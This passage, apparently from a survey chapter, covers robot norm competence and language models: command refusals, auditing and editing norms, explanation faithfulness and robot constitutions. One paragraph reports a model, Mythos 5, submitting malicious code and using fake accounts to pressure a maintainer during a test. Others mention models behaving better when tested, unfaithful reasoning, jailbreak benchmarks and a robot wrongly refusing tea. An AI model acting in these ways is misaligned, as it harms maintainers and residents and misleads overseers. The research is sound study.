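A robot also faces a conflict when a person orders it to break a norm. Briggs and colleagues list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command:

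- It knows how to do the task.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- Its role obliges it to do it for this person.
- Doing it would violate no norm.

People readily accept refusals based on the first three. Briggs and colleagues defend the other two with examples of robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Another, helping a contractor lay a floor, is told to get one more plank and tears it off the neighbor's fence.

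An explicit norm system can make the last check by looking up the norms for the action. It can also take account of people who aren't present. In *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a program called SocialBot refuses to tell Jan what Karli likes because Karli considers this impermissible.

A robot's refusal is of little use unless it deters people from repeating the order, and in one series of experiments it often did. Participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one that they had just seen it finish building. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, showed increasing distress if they insisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. When it protested while other towers were still standing, nearly everyone turned to those first. Between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot would have given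 in. The results were similar for robots of a different shape and for written protests.

The experiments show that a robot's refusal can change what people do, but not that a robot can tell when to refuse, because a hidden operator controlled the robots. The protests also included signs of distress, so some participants may have stopped out of pity rather than because the robot had persuaded them.

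How a robot words its refusal also matters. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos in which a player in a board game asked the robot Pepper either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the other player's wallet. Pepper either asked whether the person should really be requesting this or gave a rebuke that ended in "It's wrong!" Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot less for it. They found the gentle question too mild for the wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker and the robot's likeability did not fall in the same way. A robot designed only to be liked should therefore err on the side of mildness. But other studies that Briggs and colleagues cite suggest that when a robot asks a clarifying question instead of refusing an immoral request, it can weaken people's commitment to the norm.

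### Which reason should the robot give?

Sometimes a command is both wrong and beyond the robot's abilities. If Alice asks for Bob's backpack so that she can get into his laptop, a robot with weak arms could truthfully reply that the bag is too heavy, but Alice might then conclude that a stronger robot would have helped her. If the robot mentions only the norm, she might wrongly assume that it can lift the bag.

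In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, a 2025 conference paper, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people how they preferred a robot to refuse a request. In their videos, someone tells a robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The nine requests vary separately in how wrong they are and how hard they are for the robot. Each of 97 American participants saw three requests and picked the best of four refusals for each, for a total of 291 choices.

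| Reason in the refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Norm only | 132 | 45.4% |
| Norm and inability | 126 | 43.3% |
| Inability only | 13 | 4.5% |
| No reason | 20 | 6.9% |

Nearly 89% of the choices included the norm. Even when the robot was certain to fail, participants chose the refusal that mentioned only inability in just 5 of 97 cases. Some participants who wanted only the norm felt that the robot's throwing skills were irrelevant. Some who wanted both reasons thought that knowing the robot couldn't do it would stop people from asking again.

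Surprisingly, preferences hardly changed with how wrong or difficult the request was, possibly because the requests didn't vary enough. Even the requests with an empty cup averaged 4.7 for wrongness on a scale from 1 to 7, so the study doesn't show what people want when a request is only slightly improper. Participants had also read beforehand which tasks were difficult for the robot, so hearing it again was less useful. In daily use, people often don't know what a robot can do, and more of them might want to be told.

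Designers shouldn't let the robot stop checking as soon as it finds one reason to refuse. If it checked its arm strength first and went no further, it would give the answer that hardly anyone wanted.

### Language models under conflicting norms

A language model has no list of norm weights to inspect, so researchers have to infer its priorities from what it does when norms conflict. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these priorities are less stable than written weights. Models matched people's moral ratings less well after Schröder and colleagues reworded the scenarios. In NormAct, models often missed the goal or broke a norm they had just read, although every scene allowed them to satisfy both. Given an accurate description of the scene, Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner would have found the plan that broke no norms.

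The weighted approach also suggests a stricter test of consistency. Suppose a model breaks the quiet norm to warn of a hazard, leaves a hazard unannounced to protect someone's privacy, and reveals something private to keep the room quiet. No fixed set of weights could produce all three choices if the violations last equally long. The model might have a good reason, for example if the private matter was trivial in the last case. But if the pattern changed when researchers paraphrased the scenes without changing the facts, the model would have no stable ranking. SNIC, the test about choosing the right mug, includes two conflicts between norms, but a consistency test would need many more, each in several wordings.

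It would also have to look at what models do, since their stated judgments can differ from their actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, though no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replications, the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

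A questionnaire about priorities would not have revealed this. A weighted planner is less prone to this problem because the weights an engineer reads also determine the plan. It can still do harm if it misclassifies the situation, for instance by treating a real person as a simulated one.

In their paper on refusals, Briggs and colleagues warned against letting models such as GPT-3 word a robot's refusals, because people are very sensitive to the phrasing. Post-training now lets developers shape how a model refuses, which weakens this argument. Developers would still have to check that the model doesn't scold people for asking for a hint.

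### When the norm itself is unjust

For decades, many lunch counters in the American South refused to serve Black customers. Enough people followed this rule and demanded that others follow it, so by Malle's definition it was a norm. A robot waiter with perfect norm competence would have enforced it. A robot can therefore follow a norm well and still act badly. Better methods of learning norms would only have helped the robot learn segregation faster, so they don't solve this problem.

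Olson defines morality as objective norms that may give grounds for criticizing a society's norms and that might not exist in the minds or behavior of any population. If this is right, no survey of a community can establish what is moral, however large the sample. People who doubt that objective moral norms exist can still accept a weaker version of the objection, since many communities have come to condemn their own earlier norms.

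Most of the norms a robot needs concern small matters such as lines, noise and mops, and a robot that questioned them all would be unbearable. But small norms can also be unjust. Hanson and colleagues cite research suggesting that a robot that closely meets people's expectations of politeness when it refuses a command may reinforce sexist stereotypes. For example, if people expect a robot with a woman's voice to refuse more gently, a robot that does so helps preserve that norm.

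An explicit system can check a norm before adopting it. Olson's dissertation includes a moral reasoner meant to let an agent adopt other people's norms safely. People can also delete an unjust norm from the robot's list, or give a norm of equal treatment enough weight to override it, but only if they think to do so. The vacuum robot's norm against injury has a weight of 40,000, yet that norm would not help a customer who was refused service, because nobody is injured. Learning the weights from demonstrations could even make things worse. If the staff of a care home always answer the richer residents first, the robot will infer that it should rank calls that way.

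A language model learns criticism of norms along with the norms themselves. Its training text includes the arguments of both the civil rights movement and the segregationists, so it can raise objections that no engineer listed. This works best for injustices that most writers now condemn. A model trained only on newspapers from the South under segregation might well have defended whites-only lunch counters, and today's models may have similar blind spots about today's norms. Post-training can correct some of these, but only those the developer recognizes. A model that relies on its own judgment may also override a local rule that is odd but harmless, or recognize that a norm is unjust but still follow it.

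With both approaches, somebody has to decide which of a community's norms the machine should refuse to follow. At present, an engineer or a company from outside the community usually decides, and the people who live with the machine may disagree with the choice.

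## Inspecting, explaining and correcting a machine's norms

A robot that serves drinks in a care home refuses when Mrs. Lind asks for tea at seven, because it has wrongly learned that residents may not have tea after six. Months earlier a night nurse told it "no tea after six," but she meant only Mr. Hall, who sleeps badly. A robot controlled by a language model might also refuse, perhaps because its training text contained a lot of advice about caffeine and sleep in old age.

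The home's manager has to find the mistake and fix it. How easily she can do so depends on four questions:

- Which norms does the machine hold?
- Where did each one come from?
- Did a norm cause this refusal, or was the kettle empty?
- Can she change this norm without disturbing others, such as the one about Mr. Hall?

### The accountability argument

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argued that a machine needs explicit norms to explain its actions properly. They were criticizing inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes people and infers a reward function, a set of scores that would explain their behavior. They assume that people judge an action not only by the behavior but also by the agent's intention and reasons, the norms that applied, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot standing in line might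 have to explain that it wants a ticket, that this is how lines work, or how it learned what a line is. A reward function has no separate entry for any of these. It also can't show that two carers are following the same norm when one calls a nurse for a resident in pain and the other holds her hand.

Their shoplifting example shows why this matters for correcting a machine. An agent can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for getting caught is 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught, so an agent that maximizes reward will steal whenever p is below 30%. A second agent that learns by watching the first will steal too. Nobody can find and delete the faulty norm in the second agent, because it has only scores.

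Some of the paper's objections don't apply to language models. One is that a reward based only on the present situation can't express a norm that depends on earlier events, such as serving whoever asked first. A language model receives the earlier conversation along with the latest request. It can also describe intentions, reasons, norms and alternatives in fluent English. The accountability argument therefore applies to language models only if those descriptions don't match what determines their behavior.

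### Which norms does the machine hold?

If a system stores its norms explicitly, the manager can print them and search for "tea." This is quick because she knows from the complaint what to look for. Finding wrong norms before anyone complains is much harder. Reading a norm base the size of NormBank, which has 155,000 entries, would take about 430 hours at ten seconds per entry. She might also miss the mistake, because "no tea after six" looks like an ordinary house rule. Conflicts between norms are even harder to find by reading, since even 1,000 norms form 499,500 pairs.

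She could test the system instead. Scheutz told Tufts Now about a method he has patented that copies a robot's operating system and tests the copy in simulation. If the copy fails, the method can override the robot's intended actions or shut the robot down. The test would catch the tea norm only if a simulated resident asked for tea in the evening.

A written norm may also leave out its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, point out that a rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. The nurse was worried about caffeine, but her instruction, taken literally, bans chamomile tea and allows coffee, even for Mr. Hall.

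A language model has no explicit list of norms that it can print. The manager can ask about its norms for evening drinks, but its answer may not match its behavior. A tester can instead compare that behavior with the developer's published document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. For each sentence in the document, the tester writes scenes where it applies, where an exception applies and where it is irrelevant, then runs each scene many times in different wordings. This repetition is still needed when the model thinks before answering. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

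Such tests can miss rare failures. If a model breaks a norm in 1% of cases, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A robot that served 100 drinks a day at that failure rate would make about one mistake daily. The tests also cover only what the document covers. Developers are unlikely to have written about evening tea, so the tests wouldn't reveal this norm. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it than at work.

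### Where did the norm come from?

An explicit system can answer this only if its designers made it record where its norms came from. Under the 2017 learning algorithm, with a weight of 0.2 for new evidence, the tea norm would still have a wide interval after the nurse's remark. The manager could see that there was little evidence, but not who had supplied it. Olson and Forbus's theory records which statements each result depends on. With that record, the manager could trace the norm to the nurse's remark and ask her what she meant.

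Restricting who can teach the robot also helps. In Scheutz's lab, people have different levels of access, and the robot accepts new facts only from people it has reason to trust. This would stop a visitor from teaching it made-up house rules. But it wouldn't have prevented the tea norm, which came from a trusted nurse who left out a name.

The source of a language model's norm is usually much harder to establish, as with the norm about surprise parties. Researchers can sometimes narrow it down to a stage of training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. They found that internal patterns corresponding to broad moral concerns emerged during pretraining and that post-training changed them selectively. A similar comparison might show the manager whether the developer's post-training made the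 model so protective, but not which document was responsible.

### How an explicit system answers "why did you do that?"

*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) presents a method for explaining the decisions of robots whose norms are formulas in linear temporal logic. As in the earlier work on violation costs, the robot picks the plan that breaks its norms least. The norms also have strict priorities, and weights settle conflicts only between norms with the same priority.

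If someone asks the robot why it didn't bring tea, the program goes through three steps:

1. It checks whether the premise is true. If the robot did bring tea, it corrects the person.
2. It looks for any possible plan that includes bringing tea. If there is none, perhaps because the kitchen is locked, the robot answers that it was impossible.
3. Otherwise it plans again, with bringing tea as a requirement that outranks every norm. It then compares the norms that this alternative would break with the norms that the robot actually broke.

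The robot would tell Mrs. Lind that it could have brought tea, but that this would have broken a more important rule. If she asked which one, it would say that it must not bring residents tea after six. The manager can trust this answer more than a guess about why the robot didn't bring tea, because the program uses the same formulas to choose the plan and to explain it.

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues turned such explanations into English and tested them on 89 people. Their simulated robot was shopping for an owner who wanted a pair of glasses and a watch, but it could afford only one. It had a rule to leave with everything the owner wanted and a more important rule against stealing. Participants read its answers in one of three versions. The first gave full explanations in ordinary English. The second gave only vague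 ones, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The third had the same content as the first, but in wording close to the logic, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing."

Readers of the ordinary English version rated their understanding of the robot's answers and of how it made decisions higher than both other groups did. They also trusted the robot more than readers of the logical version did, but the difference in trust between the ordinary and vague versions fell just short of significance. The vague and logical versions didn't differ significantly on any measure. So a norm that an engineer can read may mean little to a care home manager until someone translates it. However, the ratings measure only whether people felt they understood the robot, and nobody tested whether they could predict its next decision.

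An explanation can also be true but incomplete. Suppose the robot has a second norm of equal importance, against carrying hot drinks when only one carer is on duty. If the manager asks why bringing tea would have been worse, the system gives the shortest list of violations that makes it worse, which might include only the tea norm. If she deletes that norm, the second one still stops the robot from bringing tea. The system can also list every norm that bringing tea would have broken, so she would do better to ask for that list.

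The 2020 method has practical limits too. It assumes that each action has one certain result and that the robot fully understands its surroundings. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of norms. The researchers tested it in a simulated shop and left physical robots to future work.

A physical robot would rely on learned perception for the facts its norms apply to. If the camera software mistakes a mug of broth for tea, the robot will refuse to bring it and explain that it may not bring tea after six. The norm did contribute to the refusal, but the manager also has to correct a classifier whose weights are no more readable than a language model's. A log of what the robot identified would at least show her where to look. Arnold and Scheutz (2022) concede in *Extended Norms*, a theoretical work on human-robot interaction, that neither statistical learning nor explicit norms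 might be sufficient in real settings.

### Do a language model's reasons match the causes?

A language model might explain its refusal by telling Mrs. Lind that caffeine could disturb her sleep. This is a sensible reason, but it may not be why the model refused. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that adds one factor to the prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. Suppose the model agrees to bring tea, but refuses once the prompt adds that Mrs. Lind is 84, and gives only caffeine as the reason. The explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out her age. An explanation that cited her age would also be unfaithful if adding her age had not changed the decision.

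The same problem can affect a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint that changes a model's answer while the written reasoning barely changes and never acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a comparison that found models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, though it tested only one kind of hint. Other research found that models can appear faithful and still omit key factors.

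Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question: does a model's explanation help an observer predict what it will do next? They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly about health, income and business, with one set of moral dilemmas. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

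(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations were informative but did not remove most of the errors. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

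Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

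An auditor who believed the first explanation would have recorded a norm that the model didn't follow. But the models answered each question only once, so some of these reversals may be chance, especially where a model's possible answers were about equally likely. Misleading explanations don't usually seem to hide prejudice. In the income task, they were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when the cases differed in sex or race.

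Another approach is to act on a model's stated reason and see whether its choice changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. One model said it had rejected a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model picked that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place didn't change its choice.

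Results across many questions were mixed. With three models and four options, the missing fact changed choices more than an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), but the difference was not significant with three other models, or with the first three when they had six options. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed choices more when Rastogi put it in the rejected profile than in one the model hadn't mentioned, so merely adding something to a rejected option can make it more attractive.

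These were factual questions, but the method would suit the tea case. The manager could tell the model that the tea is decaffeinated and, in a separate run, that the cup is blue. If Mrs. Lind gets her tea only after the first remark, caffeine probably did affect the decision.

The timing of the manager's question may matter as well. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Models that reasoned before deciding appealed mostly to duties and rules, such as treating people equally, while models that decided first and explained afterwards appealed more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved. Both kinds of explanation could be accurate, since asking a model to reason first may change how it decides. But an explanation the manager requests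 after a refusal may not resemble the reasoning the model would have written before deciding.

### Finding a norm inside the model

In principle, researchers could avoid relying on a model's words by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Yu and colleagues looked for five broad moral concerns that psychologists call moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for care, they averaged the activations for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios:

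v = average(care) − average(contrast)

The result, v, is a list of numbers describing how the model's internal state differs when a text is about care. The researchers checked v and the other directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. They also used sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into many narrower features, and found features clearly linked to particular foundations.

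They then tested whether these patterns affect what the model does. While it was answering, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations, h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concern and a negative one weakens it. Changing α shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways, so the patterns aren't just a by-product of reading moral language.

A moral foundation is too broad a category for an auditor, because care could be behind a refusal to serve evening tea, a warning about an allergy and a kind word to a lonely resident. Most of the norms a service robot needs are ordinary conventions, and Yu and colleagues used violations of these as a contrast to help isolate the moral concerns. Their models had at most 70 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Steering also shows only that a pattern can change answers, not that it caused a particular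 refusal. To test that, a researcher would have to weaken the pattern during Mrs. Lind's request and see whether the model then agreed to bring tea.

### Can one norm be changed without disturbing others?

With an explicit system, the manager can narrow the tea norm by adding the condition that the resident is Mr. Hall. Every other statement stays unchanged, but the robot's behavior may still change in ways she didn't intend. If she deletes the norm, for instance, the robot will bring Mr. Hall his tea because of a lower-priority norm to bring residents what they ask for. An engineer can check for unintended changes by running the planner on a set of typical evenings before and after the edit and comparing the plans.

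This works only if the robot consults its written norms when it acts. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses penalties to train norms into an agent's behavior. With that method, the agent must be retrained whenever a norm changes, so editing only the written statement wouldn't get Mrs. Lind her tea.

A language model's norms share the same weights, so changing one can affect others. Yu and colleagues found that the mechanisms behind different moral concerns were only partly separate. Weakening care to make the model serve evening tea might therefore also make it careless about allergies, and could affect fairness or loyalty. Further training on examples of evening tea would be a more precise correction, but the model might learn too little from them or too much. These tests, run before and after the edit, would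 help to find out:

| Request | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Mrs. Lind asks for tea at seven, in new words | The robot now brings it |
| She asks for decaffeinated coffee at eight | The robot brings it, even if it refused before |
| Mr. Hall asks for tea at seven | The robot still declines and offers something else |
| A resident asks for a cake that contains nuts, to which she is allergic | The robot still warns her |

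The first two rows show whether the correction extends far enough, and the last two whether it extends too far. An engineer who tested only the original request could easily miss both kinds of error. The four rows cover only side effects that somebody thought of, and a change to shared weights could have others.

### Would the people who hear the reasons notice a mistake?

Residents and staff hear a robot's explanations far more often than auditors do, so they might catch a wrong norm first. They also seem to want reasons. In one experiment, participants used either a humanlike robot or a web page to ask moral questions of Delphi, the model that judges everyday actions. They rated both versions as morally competent and trustworthy, but Delphi fell short because it didn't justify its verdicts. Participants were also hesitant to rely on such systems in the future.

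People may accept a reason that they wouldn't have given themselves. *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection* (Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek, 2024) presents eight scenarios in which someone asks a robot to break a norm. In one, a pharmacist asks it to dispense medication that a patient has already received. GPT-4 ranked five possible replies: agreeing, refusing without a reason, and refusing with a reason based on the context, the robot's role or both. It put agreeing last in seven scenarios and second to last in the other.

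The researchers then asked 100 people, each of whom saw one scenario, which kind of reason mattered most. Only 36 chose the kind that GPT-4 had ranked first, barely more than the roughly one-third expected by chance. GPT-4 usually preferred replies that mentioned the robot's role, such as what a good teammate or supervisor would do. When people wrote their own refusals with reasons, they referred to the context much more often than to the role.

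Nevertheless, 80 of the 100 rated GPT-4's preferred reply as appropriate or highly appropriate. The ratings depended mostly on whether people agreed with the refusal. Those who did gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those who didn't. Whether they agreed with the reason made no detectable difference, and the statistical analysis moderately favored no effect. The participants only read about the robots. GPT-4 is also an old model now and had to choose from ready-made sentences, so a current model might well give better reasons. The finding about listeners is still a warning for anyone who relies on user feedback to find mistakes. A carer who believes old people shouldn't drink tea in the evening would probably accept the refusal whatever reason the robot gave, and the manager wouldn't hear about a bad reason.

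## Systems that combine written norms with language models

The care home's manager wants norms she can read and edit, but she also wants a robot that can handle requests nobody has written a norm for. Malle and colleagues (2019) proposed a "hybrid" design for a related problem. The robot would start with a set of norms and update them through instruction, observation and advice, because it can't learn enough from observation alone.

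This leaves a lot of work to people. Researchers would first have to identify the norms that matter for a robot in a particular role and community, and give each one a context, a strength and a first estimate of its prevalence. Residents and staff would then teach the robot. Some would teach badly, and a few might try to corrupt it, as users did with the chatbot Tay. Malle and colleagues trust the community to make up for bad teachers, as it does with children. That seems optimistic for a small home where one night nurse may do most of the teaching.

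A language model can now take over part of this work. It can draft the starting norms, since models predict average American judgments well. It can describe a scene, which machines could not do in 2019. It can turn "no tea for him after six" into a norm about Mr. Hall, provided it knows who "him" is. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024), which covers systems of interacting software agents, groups the possible contributions of language models into discovering norms, reasoning about them and conforming to them. The home's teachers are still needed to supply the local norms that no text contains.

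Designers can divide the work between the language model and the written norms in several ways. The table compares three, though a system may use more than one.

| | Model proposes, people check | Norms in the prompt | Separate reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Documents, pictures or scene descriptions, and people's corrections | The request, the scene and the written norms | A report of the scene and the written norms |
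| What the model decides | Which norms or judgments to propose | What is going on, which norms apply and what to do | What is going on |
| What the written norms decide | Nothing until people approve them | Nothing directly, but they influence the model | Which actions the robot must or must not take |
| Where errors enter | Proposals that are wrong or incomplete, and reviewers who miss this | Misread scenes and misapplied norms | Misread scenes and badly written conditions |

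### People who correct a model's proposals

If the manager gives a model the staff handbook and asks for a list of house rules, the model might invent a rule or turn "should normally" into "must." *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that researchers who used ChatGPT to extract legal norms had both problems. The manager can catch an invented rule by comparing the list with the handbook, but a missing rule is harder to catch because nothing on the list draws her attention to it.

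People can also correct a model's judgments without writing any norms down. Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024), in *GRACE*, designed a system for household robots that works in three steps:

1. A program predicts whether people would agree about what the robot may do in a scene. If so, the robot relies on a language model's ratings.
2. If not, the robot asks someone for an explanation, such as that a child is standing nearby.
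3. A small neural network combines the explanation with the model's ratings and produces corrected ones.

The researchers used 3,000 pictures of homes with a robot in them. People had rated nine actions in each scene, such as vacuuming or carrying warm food, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and explained their ratings. The researchers sorted the explanations into seven categories, including safety, crowding and whether people were busy. The language model received a text summary of each scene. Its rating was the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each one. If it gave 4 a probability of 60% and 2 a probability of 40%, its rating was 3.2.

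In the table, the error is the root mean square error, which is the typical distance from people's ratings with large misses counting extra.

| Source of the ratings | Error | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Small network trained on scene features, no language model | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, corrected without explanations | 1.21 | 0.47 |
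| GPT-4o, corrected with explanations | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrected with explanations | 1.09 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o alone did worse than a small network that used no language model. Training a network on people's ratings reduced GPT-4o's error from 1.37 to 1.21, and adding explanations reduced it to 1.09. The corrected rows leave out cases without a usable explanation, so the steps aren't exactly comparable. With explanations, all five language models tested ended up at 1.08 or 1.09, including the small Llama model, whose own ratings were by far the worst. So the improvement came almost entirely from people, through the ratings in the training data and the explanations. By contrast, when researchers pooled human and model estimates of American norms, both people and models contributed.

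The explanations would probably help less in practice, because people wrote them to justify the ratings that the network had to predict. An explanation that a scene is dangerous already reveals much of its rating.

The first step, predicting whether people would agree, hardly worked. On these pictures, the best program was right 56% of the time, weighting both kinds of scene equally, when guessing would give 50%. People who tried the same task scored 45%. The errors in the table don't reflect this weakness because the network corrected the ratings regardless of the program's prediction. A real robot would often ask unnecessarily and fail to ask when it should.

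GRACE also gives the manager nothing to edit. She could read the seven categories, but their effect on the ratings is stored in the network's weights. The network can also run in reverse and suggest a reason for a set of ratings. For a picture of someone lying on a sofa, it suggested that people weren't available. That may help a robot guess why a person objects, but it isn't a norm the robot follows. The team had not yet tried the system on a robot.

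### Robot constitutions

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, put written norms into the model's prompt as robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary English that come before each request. A robot constitution works only as text in the prompt, so an edit takes effect with the next request, whereas Anthropic's constitution affects Claude through training.

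The Google DeepMind team had a model write most of the rules. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. The model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote instructions that a robot might receive in that scene, along with rules to prevent bad outcomes. A picture with a chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Next, the model looked for cases in which a rule would have bad results and amended the rule. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

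The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model's verdicts on instructions match people's. Its questions come from the altered pictures, hospital injury reports and dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. One question is about a school custodian who leaves a freshly mopped hallway without putting up a warning sign. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to say whether the instruction violated the constitution in its prompt or, if there was none, whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second, "adversary" mode, the prompt also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep strictly to its constitution if it had one.

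| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| Two lines invoking a "good person," amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two modes for the last constitution. In normal mode, that constitution improved agreement by 4.1 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer errors. Even this may overstate the benefit of the rules. The researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so the best ones probably lead partly by luck. They also acknowledge that the question about undesirability is more ambiguous, which puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. The model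 already had most of the ability, and the 32 generated rules made its verdicts worse.

Written rules made a much bigger difference in adversary mode, but the test favored them. The prompt told the model to reverse its judgment and exempted only the constitution, so a model without a constitution had nothing exempt from the reversal. A real attacker would be unlikely to tell the model to keep following its rules. The results show that specific rules are harder to twist than general ones. A model that confuses good and bad can still apply "do not exit the fenced area," but not "do what a good person would do."

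Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model that checked commands with and without a constitution. Other researchers had tricked a model that controlled a self-driving car into giving harmful commands, such as driving into a pedestrian. The second model checked the commands in seven driving situations of this kind. Without a constitution, it judged five correctly. It judged all seven correctly, still without a constitution, when the prompt also made it reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. With one constitution, it judged all seven correctly without either aid. So a second check can help even without written rules, although seven situations are very few.

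The experiments don't show what human correction adds. Sermanet and colleagues insist that people should review a constitution before a robot uses it, but the generated constitutions in the table came straight from the model. The longest has roughly 50,000 words. A constitution of that length is readable in principle, but it would be hard to audit, and few managers would read it carefully.

A model can also misapply a good rule. In a live demonstration, the model rightly refused to let someone use a knife on a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. But it also refused to let someone cut a banana, because it classed the banana as fragile, and objected to cutting an egg, because it classed the egg as a living thing. A manager could add an exception for eggs, but not for every object the model might class as fragile or alive.

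### Following a rule about what the robot can lift

A later version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models follow rules about a robot's physical limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models instructions such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of 164 cases. These limits are not social norms, but a robot has to apply both in the same way. The weight rule is clear, but the model has to judge a suitcase's weight from a picture.

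The same models were good at recognizing danger in writing. Given a short text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. With videos, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but much less for Gemini. Giving models more time to reason helped, and so did training them to reason about a robot's limits before answering. The written rule was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the improvement from training.

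Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model follows safety instructions significantly better than earlier models. Google DeepMind (2026) has also added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model directing a robot handles uncertainty about safety. In November 2026 it released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests resistance to prompts designed to make a robot's model abandon its rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attempts. However, a robot that resists these prompts can still misjudge an object such as a suitcase. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgments don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it.

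Stating social norms in the prompt also helped models in NormAct and SNIC, but in those tests someone had already chosen the right norms. A robot with a long constitution has to find the relevant rule itself.

### A separate reasoner on a small robot

If a separate program applies the norms, the language model can't talk itself out of them. Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, built such a system for Nao, a small humanoid robot. SONAR handles a conversation in these steps:

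1. Cameras, microphones and recognition software report what is around the robot, such as a face, a distance or a spoken sentence.
2. Rules give these facts a social meaning. A medium distance, for example, makes a situation "social."
3. A reasoner checks which obligations and prohibitions apply, and chooses the robot's goals and actions.
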